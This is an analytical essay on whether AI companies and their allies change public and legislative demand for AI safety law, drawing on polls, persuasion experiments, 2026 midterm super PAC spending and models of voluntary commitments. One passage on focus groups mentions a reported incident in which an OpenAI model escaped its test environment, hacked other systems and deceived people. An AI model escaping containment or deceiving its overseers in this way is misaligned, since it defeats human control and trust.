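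Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports an even higher figure, with 89% in favour of making AI companies disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. Verasight, a polling firm, sponsored the survey itself and questioned 1,690 adults in June 2026. The published answers range from strong support to strong opposition with no "not sure" option, so people without a view could not say so.

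Many respondents admitted uncertainty when the survey let them. The firm asked whom they trusted more to decide whether a model was safe, the US government or Anthropic, which were then in a public dispute over a new model. 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the dispute to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. People can be unfamiliar with one dispute and still firmly believe in disclosure. But a third of respondents also declined to judge the motives behind the industry's own regulatory proposals, and about as many would not say who should decide when government and companies disagree about safety.

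Verasight found that 89% also wanted independent experts to review powerful systems before release, the same share that supported disclosure, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. A poll like this would have given California's legislators no reason to keep disclosure in SB 53 rather than audits. When voters approve of every measure a pollster names, they leave the choice among them to the people negotiating the bill.

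The same polls are a problem for Lindblom's idea that the public asks only for what business is willing to give. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 68% preferred a formal review of advanced AI, like the one for new drugs, to a light-touch approach. And 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. People tend to agree with statements put to them, but not enough to explain a margin of 82% to 8%. Americans are willing to limit a company's freedom to build. Lindblom could reply that they said so only after a pollster raised the idea, and that he was concerned with what people demand unprompted, which these polls barely measure.

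### When do people follow a leader's cue?

*The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, gives the standard account of how leaders influence opinion, the receive-accept-sample model. People receive a message only if they pay some attention to politics. They accept it unless they notice that it conflicts with their values, which often requires knowing who is behind it. When a pollster calls, they sample from the considerations they have accepted, so their answer depends on which ones come to mind first rather than on a stored opinion.

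Sampling explains why wording matters so much. A question that mentions biological weapons brings different considerations to mind from one about innovation. The model also implies that a persuasive message often most affects people who follow politics a little, because those who ignore politics never hear the message and those who follow it closely can recognise and resist a message from a source they disagree with.

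*Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of opinion on immigration, summarises earlier findings that elite cues work best when people see the cue as close to their own beliefs, when the issue is complex, and when people know or care little about it. AI safety is complex, and many people admit to knowing little about it. Party loyalty also gives them less guidance than usual. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better than Donald Trump, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans was smallest on AI regulation, though it was still 65 points. This gives other sources of cues, including company leaders, more room to influence opinion.

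Cues from leaders influence people less when they also know what a policy would do. In two experiments published in 2011, John Bullock (not the Bullock who studied trust in AI companies) gave people descriptions of policies along with party leaders' positions. The content of the policy affected their attitudes at least as much as the party cues did. He added that people rarely have even modest information about a policy. On AI, a leader's statements should therefore influence voters most now, while they know little about the policies, and less once they learn what a bill would do.

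A source that people dislike can also reduce support for whatever it endorses. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), another report on the June survey, describes a small experiment in which the firm asked about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. It told a random part of the sample that the proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders. Support was 69% without Sanders' name and 64% with it. Among Republicans, it fell from 59% to 48%. If the two groups were the same size, a five-point difference is near the limit of what chance alone could plausibly produce, but the larger drop among Republicans is harder to explain by chance.

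Company leaders might be in a similar position to Sanders among Republicans. In the same survey, 43% of adults thought that the industry's regulatory proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. The wording slightly favored the first answer, because it included an explanation of how companies might gain by shaping the rules. But even strong distrust of companies would not make every statement from them counterproductive. People tend to believe a car dealer who warns them about the brakes, even if they discount the dealer's praise for the car. An executive who says that AI could be dangerous also appears to be speaking against the company's interest, whatever the real motive, and could be more convincing for that reason.

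In the summer of 2026, the American opinion research firm Engagious came close to testing whether company leaders can change citizens' minds. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

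For the August round, the researchers replaced the three executives with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like conjecture now seemed plausible. This fits Bullock's view that information can do more than a cue. But the firm also rewrote other parts of the script and used small groups without random assignment, so the change in reaction could have had several causes.

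The focus groups also suggest that belief in catastrophe affects people's policy preferences less than campaigners on either side assume. Participants in the July round supported all six interventions in the script, including compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Their concerns about jobs, privacy and harm to children were enough for them to support the measures. An executive who convinced such people that extinction was likely or unlikely might not change what they wanted from a law.

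### What experiments on AI messages found

Some critics suspected that warnings of extinction helped AI companies by drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes, and so weakening demand for rules on present products. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such warnings distract people in this way. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

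The researchers showed each treated participant five news headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group saw none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*. Reading about existential risk for a minute or two had a modest effect, raising people's rating of AI's capacity to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third.

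Reading about extinction did not reliably reduce worries about present harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read about it rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result. This did not recur in the larger third experiment, where participants in all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

These experiments are good evidence against the claim that extinction talk makes ordinary people forget about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about politics, because a legislative committee short of time may have to choose between issues even if readers can worry about both. The experiments also took place in 2024, when the public had heard prominent warnings for at least a year, so they measured the added effect of a few more headlines. The reported results cover beliefs about risk, not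 which laws people wanted.

Worry about extinction may not be what makes people act, either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. Talking about the end of humanity was therefore an inefficient way for company leaders to arouse or redirect the public, if that was their aim.

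Other critics blame the vocabulary of AI companies and journalists, who often write that models "think" or "decide". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, recruited Americans online and kept 815 who passed a reading test. Of these, 718 read neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, in versions with and without this human-like language. The researchers questioned everyone before and after about topics such as losing control of AI, who is responsible for harm, and whether safety testing works.

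The wording made almost no difference. The data favoured no meaningful effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other, how good AI would be at teaching. A single session can't rule out a slow effect from years of exposure, but the results suggest that campaigns to replace such language would not change many opinions soon.

The other 97 participants read a packet the researchers called "Doomsday", which contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if there was a change than if there was none, was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for testing. Surprisingly, the evidence was inconclusive on whether people became more afraid of losing control of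 AI.

The result on testing bears most directly on demand, because developers already test their systems. Readers who stop believing in testing might ask for stricter measures or conclude that nothing will help, and Hou and colleagues did not ask about regulation, which leaves both possible. The finding is also less solid than its Bayes factor implies. The Doomsday group had no comparison group, and the questions about testing were different before and after reading, in the same order for everyone. If the later questions were harder to answer optimistically, confidence would have appeared to fall even if reading had no effect. The result on AI's effect on society doesn't have this problem, because that question stayed the same.

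None of these experiments varied who was speaking, but at least one other does. Zhang's data set for *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) comes from an online experiment with 635 Chinese adults in April 2026. Each participant saw a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed to one of six sources, including AI companies, scientists, governments and an AI itself. The data cover how credible people found the post, how much they feared AI and how far they trusted AI and science, but not which rules they wanted.

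No published experiment seems to have shown people the same argument for a safety measure with and without a developer's name on it, then asked what the law should require. The test would be cheap, since Verasight did the equivalent with Sanders' name in an ordinary opinion poll. A fuller version would compare a named executive with a named academic, include both warnings and reassurances, and ask people to choose between measures such as disclosure, audits and licensing. Until someone runs it, claims that company leaders have changed what the public wants from AI law rest on inference, as do claims that they can't. Whether paid advertising changes minds is a separate question, because it repeats a message far more often than an experiment does.

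### The extinction statement of May 2023

Company heads' best-known attempt to influence opinion on AI risk was a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It called for preventing extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did many academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field.

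*Big bang, low bar* recounts that existential risk was discussed that year at the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. It also describes a hostile reaction. The editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks, and *The Washington Post* published an article dismissing the danger as purely hypothetical. Readers who took cues from scientists therefore got mixed messages within weeks.

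Public concern rose over the same period. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. Two polls eight months apart can't show how much of the rise, if any, the statement caused, because other events could also have raised concern. ChatGPT was only weeks old at the time of the first poll. Before the second, OpenAI released GPT-4, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks, and Altman testified before the Senate.

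Polls taken closer to the statement have different weaknesses. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) uses a telephone survey of 1,506 people that the German government commissioned for 26 to 28 June 2023, four weeks after the statement. The survey included a question about AI becoming uncontrollable, but there is no earlier figure to compare the answers with. It does show that Germans' support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate, an issue the one-sentence statement did not address.

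The American survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed is more promising, because it ran from May to July 2023. The data are public, so anyone could compare people who answered shortly before 30 May with those who answered shortly after. The comparison would need care, since early and late respondents may differ in other ways and other AI news appeared in the same weeks. The published analysis pools the whole period. Respondents were worried about AI, but most did not share the signatories' concern about extinction. On average, they rated the claim that AI may harm future generations at 5.07 out of 7, and the claim that it is likely to cause human extinction at 3.86, just below the midpoint.

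Even a perfect before-and-after poll could not show whether company heads changed people's minds, because independent scientists signed the same sentence on the same day. Any effect could have come from Hinton and Bengio rather than from Altman and Amodei. The sentence also named no law, audit, licence or pause, so it could have made people want more safety, but it gave them no reason to prefer the kind that developers already supplied.

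## Do paid campaigns and election spending change what voters and politicians ask for?

A company that dislikes a proposed AI law can try to change what voters want or make legislators afraid to act on it. People with large stakes in AI companies paid for both kinds of effort in the American midterm elections of November 2026. There is little evidence that they changed voters' minds about AI, and the evidence that they frightened legislators is mostly circumstantial. In the most expensive race, supporters of stricter rules spent more than their opponents.

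### How a single-issue super PAC works

The AI groups copied the cryptocurrency industry. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the crypto industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, built a huge fund, used it to punish candidates who wanted regulation the industry opposed, and gave money to allies and potential allies in both parties. In 2024 crypto groups spent $40 million on the Ohio Senate race, and the Democrat Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry, lost his seat. Fairshake took credit for his defeat almost immediately (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

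In 2024 Fairshake, which is funded by the crypto industry, spent about $10 million on advertisements against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California. The advertisements attacked her honesty and never mentioned crypto. Such advertisements can't change what voters want crypto law to be, because voters learn nothing about it from them, but they can change who wins and what other politicians expect to happen if they oppose the industry.

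The threat of election spending can influence politicians even if the money is never spent. Americans for Financial Reform's *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections* reports that crypto and AI groups often boasted to the media about their funds before spending most of the money. The biggest AI group, Leading the Future, said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the group's fundraising at over $75 million. The larger figure covers more organisations and makes the threat look bigger.

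These groups also spend on candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026) calculated in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* that safe bets made up 61% of the contests crypto and AI super PACs spent on, but only 18% of the dollars. This spending earns goodwill from the winners and makes the groups look powerful. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries and one had lost, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Its rival Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost one. Because the two groups have opposing aims, the popularity of their views on AI can't explain both records.

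### How much do political advertisements persuade?

*The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 randomised experiments on 34,000 people, using advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, seeing an advertisement changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and changed voting intentions by less than one percentage point. Advertisements that attacked a candidate worked about as well as those that praised one.

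Voters see a campaign's advertisements many times, so field experiments are a better guide to the total effect. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, randomised the timing of television advertising for Texas governor Rick Perry. A week of heavy advertising raised his support by about five points, but the gain had disappeared a week later. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments, mostly on mail, phone calls and home visits. Their best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice in general elections was zero. They found larger effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

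A super PAC that wants to change who sits in Congress should therefore spend early, in primaries, or in races close enough for a percentage point to change the result. The AI groups spent most of their money in primaries. None of these experiments tested whether advertisements change which laws people want, but an effect that fades within a week would be unlikely to create lasting demand.

### Leading the Future and Public First

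Leading the Future started in August 2025. Its largest donors included Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its stated mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI. In practice, it wants light national rules that override state laws. Journalists often call the group OpenAI-linked, but the donors they name are an executive and investors, whose views may differ from OpenAI's.

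Public First appeared a few months later to counter it. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, which advocates stronger safeguards and more oversight. Each network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, so it can support candidates in either party's primaries.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026, on the condition that the group not spend it on elections. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says the gift was restricted to policy education. The condition was Anthropic's choice, since American companies may generally give unlimited sums to super PACs, though federal contractors may not.

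Despite the restriction, Anthropic's gift may have freed money for elections. This would have happened if Public First Action had already planned to spend $20 million from other donors on policy education. Otherwise, the gift paid for additional education and left the election budget unchanged. Outsiders would need the group's internal budgets to tell which happened.

### How much did they spend?

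White counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, using federal filings up to election day. Bloomberg counted about $110 million. White's total covers only independent expenditures, meaning money spent to support or oppose particular candidates without coordinating with them. It leaves out salaries, state elections and general advertising about AI. A broader count could easily reach Bloomberg's figure without contradicting hers, but the totals alone don't show which items make up the difference.

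A count of spending on federal races misses state elections, where spending might affect AI safety laws most directly because states have passed most of them so far. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that super PACs funded by Meta were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates, and that Meta and Google together created a $10 million fund for California's legislative races.

The federal total is also a poor guide to which party the AI industry prefers. White's figures show $50.2 million helping Democrats and $28.8 million helping Republicans, but Sledge found that the two main networks spent $21.3 million on opposite sides of a single Democratic primary in New York. Without that race, spending to help each party was almost equal.

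### The fight over Alex Bores

That primary was for New York's 12th District, a wealthy and very Democratic part of Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assembly member and former computer engineer, had written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge's total implies closer to $13 million for Bores. On either figure, his supporters spent far more than Leading the Future.

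Leading the Future began its campaign against Bores because of an AI law, but its advertisements attacked him partly over immigration. They tied him to his former employer Palantir, a data company whose software immigration officers use. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) report in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Bores said he had left because of that work. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, is himself one of Leading the Future's donors.

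The group also said that Anthropic and its investors had bought Bores. His rivals repeated the charge, and one of them, Jack Schlossberg, told Bores at a debate that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". The money spent supporting Bores may therefore have hurt him as well as helped him. But the charge is wrong about the order of events, because Bores wrote his bill before the super PACs took sides. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor who pledged about $3.5 million, said he got involved because of threats against candidates who wanted AI regulation.

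Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, although the side supporting Bores spent more than the side opposing him. The two groups' spending of over $20 million on Bores surely affected the race, but the result can't show how. Lasher had worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and voters had other reasons to choose among a crowded field of Democrats. Perhaps the attacks did more damage than the praise could repair, or the two cancelled out and voters decided on other grounds.

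The result is even harder to interpret because Lasher had supported the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety. A week before the vote, Carson called him "very good on AI issues" and said, "We win either way." Leading the Future kept its opponent out of Congress but didn't replace him with someone who wanted lighter rules, so the $8.1 million seems to have done very little to change what this district's representative would ask for.

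The spending may have had more effect as a warning to other politicians. Bores complained that it would deter them from regulating AI. A state legislator thinking of writing a similar bill could conclude that it would bring an expensive attack and possibly end their chances of a career in Congress. But they could also conclude that Public First would spend millions defending them, and that the fight would make an obscure assembly member nationally known. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Bores later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." To find out which conclusion legislators reached, researchers could compare how many AI safety bills legislators sponsored before and after the campaign, focusing on legislators who planned to run for higher office.

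Some candidates seem to have changed what they said in the hope of getting money. According to a *New York Times* report relayed by the newsletter Ben's Bites, candidates were using social media posts and niche buzzwords on their websites to attract crypto and AI super PACs. Money can change what politicians ask for in this way without first changing what voters want. But a buzzword on a website is a weak commitment, and some of these candidates may have held the views already.

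### Why the November results prove so little

After the primaries, the two networks cut their spending from $50.7 million to $8.5 million by late October, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Only 5% of their direct spending up to then had gone to contested general election races. Sledge attributes the cut to the groups realising how unpopular AI had become, and Leading the Future did still have tens of millions of dollars. But supporting safe candidates had been part of the strategy from the start, and Sledge also suggested that the aim might be to gain a few allies who could stop a bill.

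The races below come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). They include the South Carolina race, which drew the largest amount either network put toward a competitive general election race.

| Race | AI-related spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
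| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her | Don Davis (Democrat) |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |
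| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Pete Ricketts (Republican) |

Stan gives a higher figure of $4.8 million for South Carolina, where Andrews had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Public First described the results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But the Republican it backed in Alabama lost, as did most Republicans backed by either side in close races.

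Party explains the pattern much better than AI policy does. Friedman (2026) reports in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* that Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats, and that NBC projected they would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993. Republicans with no connection to AI money lost for the same reasons. Crypto groups, whose dispute with Democrats was not about AI, spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate and failed. Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’*, describes defeats that night for a candidate backed by Elon Musk and for two billionaire candidates.

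A fairer test would compare Republicans backed by AI money with similar Republicans who weren't, and measure how far each fell short of the party's usual vote. The test would still be imperfect because the groups chose whom to support. Their money would look more effective than it was if they avoided weak candidates, and less effective if they focused on struggling ones.

Other evidence from the same period is a better guide to what people wanted. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on election day, according to Stan. Sledge noticed general election candidates competing to appear the stronger supporter of AI safety, the opposite of what Leading the Future was paying for. Some legislators were evidently more afraid of voters than of the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Congress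 was discussing strict bills a month after the election, which suggests that the campaign had not deterred every legislator, though nobody can know how many more such bills there would have been without it.

### Influencers, fake accounts and a talk show

Companies and their allies can also pay for persuasion that doesn't look like advertising. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) explains that Leading the Future has links to Build American AI, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Much of what outsiders know about campaigns like Build American AI's comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies.

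Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced links in X posts to a tracking address used by Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm. More than 80 influencers had posted such links to AI-related articles. The firm's archived terms promised creators a fee for each click or other action, so Model Republic inferred that the influencers were probably paid. It found at least two dozen AI campaigns, most of which favoured the industry or opposed regulation.

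One post said it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. That is good evidence that the nonprofit paid for one campaign, but it doesn't show that it paid for the other posts. The most common themes included attacks on both Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", which a group tied to OpenAI's president would be unlikely to pay for. Several clients with different aims probably used the same firm. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI, so safety advocates may have paid for some posts too.

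Another Model Republic investigation, *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, found more than 400 accounts that appeared to belong to invented people. From November 2025 they posted thousands of messages, mostly against limits on selling advanced chips to China. They defended the chipmaker Nvidia, insulted legislators who supported the limits, and dismissed calls to slow AI development. The accounts had spent years promoting other causes, including one side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests someone was renting them out.

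OpenAI openly bought TBPN, a technology talk show. TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, says the company did so "to help shape the narrative", which is AFP's wording rather than OpenAI's.

| Activity | Admitted or openly stated | Inferred | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencer posts | One post named Build American AI as its sponsor | More than 80 influencers were probably paid | Who paid for most of the campaigns |
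| Fake accounts | Nvidia knows of the accounts and says it can't identify their source | A single network runs them | Whether anyone connected with Nvidia paid |
| TBPN | OpenAI owns the show | OpenAI wanted to influence how people discuss AI | Whether the purchase changed the coverage |

None of this evidence measures persuasion. A paid post might reach a million people without changing anyone's mind, or it might give a few congressional staff a talking point. Its main advantage over an ordinary advertisement is that readers can't tell who paid for it, which in Zaller's model makes a message harder to resist. Undisclosed campaigns could therefore be more persuasive than the experiments on labelled advertisements suggest.

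### Who pays for safety advocacy?

Safety advocates also depend on wealthy donors, some of whom have a financial interest in Anthropic. Carson told Brown and colleagues that Public First had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything. He presented this as proof that the group was not a tool of one company, and described the contest as between "two philosophical movements". But he didn't name the organisations, and in February 2026 Anthropic was the only donor that Public First Action had disclosed. The public therefore can't check his account, just as it can't check who funds Build American AI.

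Philanthropists funded AI safety research and advocacy for years before these super PACs existed. One of the largest funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, another early Anthropic investor, co-founded the Future of Life Institute. This overlap is reasonable grounds for suspicion, because a rule requiring companies to publish safety frameworks would burden Anthropic little and might burden its rivals more.

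The money doesn't always serve the company's interests, however. The strict limits that the Future of Life Institute wants would constrain Anthropic as much as anyone. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also concerned about AI risk before Anthropic existed, so their investment and their donations may both come from that concern. Andreessen argued against regulating technology long before he funded Leading the Future, so he could say something similar. Either side's influence could still be harmful even if its donors are sincere, though their financial interest doesn't make their arguments wrong.

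Spending by Leading the Future and by Anthropic supports rules that the donors could accept, but there is no proof that either's spending changed demand. Polls already showed public support for testing, disclosure and government oversight, so Public First may have been paying to promote views that most voters held. That would make its job easier than its opponent's, and its effect harder to detect.

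### What better disclosure would reveal

Super PACs have to report their donors and spending, so White and Sledge could add up the totals. But Build American AI and Public First Action can keep their donors secret. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's findings. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

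A rule that made politically active nonprofits name their large donors would show who gave Carson's $30 million and who pays for Build American AI. If influencers also had to name whoever paid for a political post, readers could discount it as they do an ordinary advertisement. Investigators would no longer have to work out payments from tracking links. Neither rule would stop an anonymous network abroad, because its operators already hide who they are.

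Researchers also couldn't tell from names alone whether the money worked. They would need to know where and when each message ran, to compare opinion in those places with opinion in similar places where it didn't run. Campaigns already hold these records, and many test their advertisements on random samples before paying to broadcast them. Leading the Future and Public First may therefore know much more than the public does about whether their messages change what people want from AI law.

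## Do voluntary safety commitments reduce support for binding law?

When companies promise to behave well, a law can look unnecessary. In one set of experiments on environmental policy, such promises lowered support for strict rules among voters, activists and officials, mostly when the whole industry took part. Other studies found little effect or the opposite effect. Nobody appears to have run the same experiment on AI. AI developers made two major sets of promises to governments in 2023 and 2024 and kept them unevenly.

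### Three points on a line

We can place possible AI rules on a line from lax to strict. The status quo is at *q*, a modest voluntary step at *v* and a strict law at *p*, so that *q* < *v* < *p*. For example, *q* might be developers testing their models however they like, *v* a public promise to test for certain dangers, and *p* a legal requirement to get a licence before releasing a model.

Suppose each voter has a favourite point on the line and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Before the promise, voters choose between *q* and *p*, and those with favourites above the midpoint, (*q* + *p*)/2, support the law. After the promise, they choose between *v* and *p*, and the midpoint rises to (*v* + *p*)/2. With invented positions of *q* = 0, *v* = 20 and *p* = 100, it rises from 50 to 60. Voters with favourites between 50 and 60 now oppose a law they used to support, although they haven't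 changed their minds about how strict the rules should be. If favourites are spread evenly from 0 to 100, support for the law falls from 50% to 40%.

This is forestalling in its simplest form. The problem looks partly solved, so the law has less to add.

But a promise can also change what voters want. Someone who has never worried about dangerous models may conclude that the danger is real because companies are spending money to reduce it. And if companies adopt a safeguard and stay profitable, it becomes harder to argue that a law would ruin them. In the example, if every voter's favourite moved up by 10 points, support for the law would return to exactly 50%. A promise may also have no effect if voters never hear of it, don't believe it or already hold firm views.

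### Why a company would volunteer

Economists have studied the same situation from the company's side. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that consumers have to pay for political action, since they must learn about an issue, organise and lobby. Write B for the benefit consumers get from a given level of protection and K for the cost of a campaign. Consumers will campaign for the law only if

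B(*p*) − B(*v*) > K.

A company can prevent the campaign by raising *v*, the value of its voluntary steps to consumers, until the law's added benefit no longer exceeds the cost of campaigning for it. If the law would be worth 100 to consumers and a campaign would cost them 70, voluntary steps worth 30 are enough, because the law would then add only 70. The company can do less when it is harder for people to organise.

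Consumers lose nothing in this example, because a successful campaign would also have left them with 30 (100 minus 70). Forestalling can therefore save everyone the cost of a political fight. But this assumes that consumers know what the voluntary steps are worth. If they believe the steps are worth 30 when they are worth 5, they give up the campaign and end up 25 worse off. This mistake is easy to make with AI safety because it is a credence good.

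Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also studied releases of toxic chemicals. They used growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that companies responded by releasing less. This fits the theory, though customers and employees in places where such groups are growing may also care more about pollution.

Egorov and Harstad (2015), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model a company and a regulator that each wait for the other to act. Both prefer self-regulation to a law, because a law brings inspections and paperwork, but the company would most like to do nothing. The regulator waits if the company seems likely to self-regulate soon, while the company self-regulates only if it expects a law. Neither can follow a predictable plan, so each acts at a random time. The company self-regulates just often enough to keep the regulator willing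 to wait.

A regulator may wait years for a company to regulate itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that self-regulation is worth 10 a year to the regulator, a law is worth 8 a year after enforcement costs, and the regulator discounts the future at 5% a year. In the model, the regulator will then tolerate an average wait of five years. If enforcement is more expensive and the law is worth only 5, the average wait rises to twenty years. The regulator gains nothing by waiting, because the delay cancels out the savings from avoiding a law.

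In this model, the possibility of self-regulation delays the law even before any company has made a pledge. Polls taken just before and just after a pledge would not detect this delay. In the 2017 version, Egorov and Harstad add that their predictions fit the fact that the United States relies more on self-regulation and Europe more on public regulation.

### A weak promise from everyone

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary steps reduce demand for laws. They surveyed 1,708 adults, two samples of environmental activists (2,374 and 1,722) reached with help from the conservation group Audubon, and two samples of government officials (923 and 608). Respondents rated their support for strict laws from 0 to 100. The laws covered six environmental issues and included a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink.

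Respondents then considered voluntary programmes that differed in breadth and depth, and rated the strict laws again. A programme was broad if every company in the industry joined and narrow if half did. It was deep if companies promised a lot and shallow if they promised a little. For plastic packaging, deep meant containers with 70% recycled content and shallow meant 30%, according to a summary for general readers by Malhotra (2019).

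When every company joined, even shallow programmes reduced public support for the strict laws by about 10 points, from 50. Officials' support fell by 9 points, from 39, and activists' by 11 to 14 points. When only half the companies joined, support fell by between almost nothing and 3 points.

The number of companies taking part therefore mattered much more than how much each one promised, so a modest promise made by many companies is a bargain for an industry. For example, an industry might have ten equal companies, where each percentage point of recycled content costs a company one unit and companies outside the programme use no recycled material.

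| Programme | Cost to the industry | Average recycled content | Fall in support for the strict law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten companies promise 30% | 300 | 30% | About 10 points |
| Five companies promise 30% | 150 | 15% | 0 to 3 points |
| Five companies promise 70% | 350 | 35% | 0 to 3 points |

The broad, shallow programme costs 30 units for each point of support it removes, compared with at least 50 for the narrow, shallow programme and at least 117 for the narrow, deep one. Five ambitious companies would spend more money and do more for the environment than ten unambitious ones, but they would get much less political protection.

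Deepening a broad, shallow programme would also bring the industry little benefit for the extra effort. The researchers simulated who would win under different balances of political power. Supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases without a voluntary programme, 16% with a broad, shallow one and 4% with a broad, deep one. In the packaging example, the first 300 units reduce the supporters' share of wins by 52 percentage points, and the next 400 reduce it by only 12 more. These percentages are shares of hypothetical balances of power, not the chances that a real law would pass.

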